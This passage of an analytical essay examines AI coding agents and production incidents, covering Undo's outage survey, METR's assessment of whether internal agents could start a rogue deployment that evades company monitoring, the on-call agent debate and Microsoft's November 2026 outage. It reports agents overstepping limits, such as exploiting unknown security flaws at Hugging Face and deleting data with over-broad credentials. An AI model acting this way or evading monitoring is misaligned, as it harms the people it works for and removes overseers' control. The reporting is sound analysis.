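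*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a July and August survey of 300 senior engineering leaders by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. Of these, 81 percent said that in the previous six months their organisation had suffered an outage or another production incident *linked to* AI coding tools. LeadDev, a website for engineering managers, published the article in October 2026 with a less careful summary, which said that four in five organisations had suffered outages "as a result of AI code".

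An incident can be much smaller than an outage, and a link to an incident does not establish its cause. All the respondents worked at large US and UK companies with complicated, mission-critical software, so the result does not describe organisations in general.

Undo's 81 percent figure, even if accurate, would not show that AI-written code is riskier than other code. Suppose a company has five production incidents in six months, uses AI tools for 30 percent of its changes, and the AI-assisted changes are as safe as the rest. The chance that none of the five incidents involves an AI-assisted change is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17 percent, so 83 percent of such companies would truthfully report an incident linked to AI. Undo's result is about what one would expect if AI made no difference, although it is also compatible with AI making things much worse.

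Respondents also put the share of AI-generated code that reaches production before their engineers fully understand it at 35 percent, and 79 percent said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. The 35 percent figure is an estimate by managers, and Undo has a commercial interest in code that people struggle to understand. But it is consistent with the measurements by He and colleagues, which showed much more code and a smaller share of it with written comments from reviewers.

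A better survey would compare the incident rates of changes made with and without AI, but many companies probably could not answer it because they do not record which changes involved AI.

### Permissions, logs and stopping an agent

The deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS had more to do with credentials and backups than with code review, and the large surveys include little about credentials or backups. McKinsey compared the companies that profit most from AI with other companies on 11 practices. One of these is deciding when a person must check a model's output, but none covers what permissions agents have, whether the company logs incidents, or whether staff can stop an agent and undo its work.

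McKinsey asked which risks companies were working to reduce. The 92 respondents whose organisations gained most from AI were much more likely than others to mention unauthorised or unintended actions. Working to reduce that risk could mean anything from using a read-only database account to adding a paragraph to a policy document.

Most of what the public knows about agents' permissions therefore comes from cases where they were too broad, as at Amazon and PocketOS. These cases show that capable companies make this mistake, but not how many other companies do.

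METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most detailed assessment of agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission.

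METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very resistant to the companies' security and monitoring. It expected this resistance to grow substantially within months. OpenAI's slow response to its agents' message boards soon made the concern about monitoring look reasonable.

The companies could leave METR's exercise at any point without the public finding out, and could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. But none of the four had the right to approve the public report, and METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR's conclusion is probably a little milder than a fully independent one would have been.

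It also describes companies with whole teams studying how models misbehave. A business like PocketOS has nobody to read its agent's reasoning and depends on the defaults its suppliers choose.

### Should an agent be the first to respond to an outage?

Many software companies keep an engineer on call at all hours to respond to alarms. Boris Tane, whom Hochstein quotes and disputes, thinks agents can now do most of this work. He proposes that an agent investigate every alarm, fix what it can and wake a person only for a new kind of problem, "with the evidence already assembled". Tane has started a company based on this idea, so he is not neutral, though he also predicts that most teams will not adopt it.

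The proposal is attractive because many alarms are routine, and an engineer just woken at three in the morning is not at their best either.

Hochstein accepts that agents may be complex enough to control other systems. Under Ashby's law, a controller must be complex enough to cope with everything that can go wrong in the system it controls. But the same complexity makes agents hard for people to predict. He points to the Hugging Face break-in, where agents used previously unknown security flaws to get their work done, behavior people would consider unreasonable in a colleague. He expects more capable models to be even harder to predict.

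Hochstein worries about an agent that tries to repair an unfamiliar failure, makes it worse and keeps trying. When engineers arrive, they have to understand both the original failure and everything the agent has changed since, perhaps while it is still making changes. He compares this with air accidents caused partly by automatic controls behaving unexpectedly, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

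Tane and Hochstein mainly disagree about whether an agent will recognise a problem it cannot handle. Tane's design depends on the agent calling a person when it meets such a problem. The evidence so far is discouraging. In many of the harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent had already seen signs of the hazard but never named it as a danger. In Undo's survey, 93 percent of the engineering leaders said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong root-cause diagnosis. The survey result doesn't show how often this happens, though, and engineers misdiagnose outages too.

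Amazon's Kiro outage, in which engineers reportedly let the agent work without intervening, may be the closest real example.

A company could get much of what Tane offers at a lower risk. An agent that can only read logs and measurements can still collect evidence before anyone is awake. The company could then allow it a few repairs that are easy to undo, such as restarting a single server, and make it stop and call someone after two failed attempts. Engineers would also need one switch that cuts off the agent's access, so that it can't interfere when they take over. With these limits, the company would respond more slowly to some failures that a less restricted agent could have fixed.

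### The outages of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Microsoft's email service lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. People in more than 70 countries reported problems, and British hospitals cancelled some operations, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), which quotes an outside estimate of $7 billion in losses.

Online rumours blamed Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage on the company's layoffs of experienced staff or its growing reliance on AI, according to Nickelsburg's *As Microsoft services return online, company says outage wasn't caused by AI*. Microsoft replied that the outage was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents", as quoted in ABP Live's *Microsoft Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage* (2026).

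Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that pass traffic to the company's email service. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that a July fix introduced the defect, which caused no visible trouble for more than three months. Microsoft's tests missed it because they used different traffic and less powerful machines.

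Three ordinary conditions then coincided. Almost 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was offline, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American demand reached its daily peak. Some servers froze, and the system automatically sent their traffic to others, which froze too. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding. Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a bad change could not quickly undo this one, which was months old.

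If Microsoft had believed the rumours, it might have restricted its coding agents and left the tests unchanged, in which case the next defect of this kind would also have passed them.

Woodruff cites a tracker that lists 63 major outages at four large cloud companies since 2020. Nineteen of them were in 2026, more than twice the yearly average for the earlier years. This increase in listed outages coincided with the spread of coding agents, so it is understandable that people suspected AI. But many other things changed in those years too, including the load that AI products put on data centres, and the tracker may cover recent outages more completely.

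Several other organisations had failures within days of Microsoft's. The US aviation regulator stopped all departures for over four hours on 13 November, and United Airlines and the bank Chase also had trouble. Woodruff argues that people had written and reviewed all the software involved in the traditional way. He expects AI to make such failures more common because nobody can read code as fast as AI writes it. His claim about who wrote the software is too confident, since the regulator was still looking for the root cause of its failure when he wrote. But he concedes the main point against him, that nobody can name a November outage caused by AI-written code.

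Microsoft's denial is also inconclusive. The company sells AI agents, so it has a reason to protect their reputation. It first blamed the outage on a problem with a network capacity upgrade, soon replaced that explanation with a Windows defect, and denied any role for AI before it had published a full explanation. "Not related to AI / agents" might also mean only that no agent triggered the outage, in which case a developer could still have used AI to write the July fix. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out any use of AI tools, but outsiders cannot check this.

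Microsoft's denial is still more convincing than Amazon's statements about Kiro, because Microsoft followed it with a 15-page report whose explanation of the outage does not depend on an agent being involved. Even if AI had helped write the fix, the unrepresentative tests and the failed barriers between groups of servers would explain why one defect did so much damage.

The outage gives some support to each side of the on-call debate. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*, relaying a Reuters report on internal memos, says engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats and struggled to see the whole problem because the evidence was scattered. Microsoft now plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse data on the health of its systems, a cautious version of Tane's proposal. But the automatic redirection of traffic, a sensible response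 to most failures, spread this one. Servers that engineers restarted froze again under the waiting traffic, so an agent that had learned to restart frozen servers could have kept restarting them without fixing the problem.
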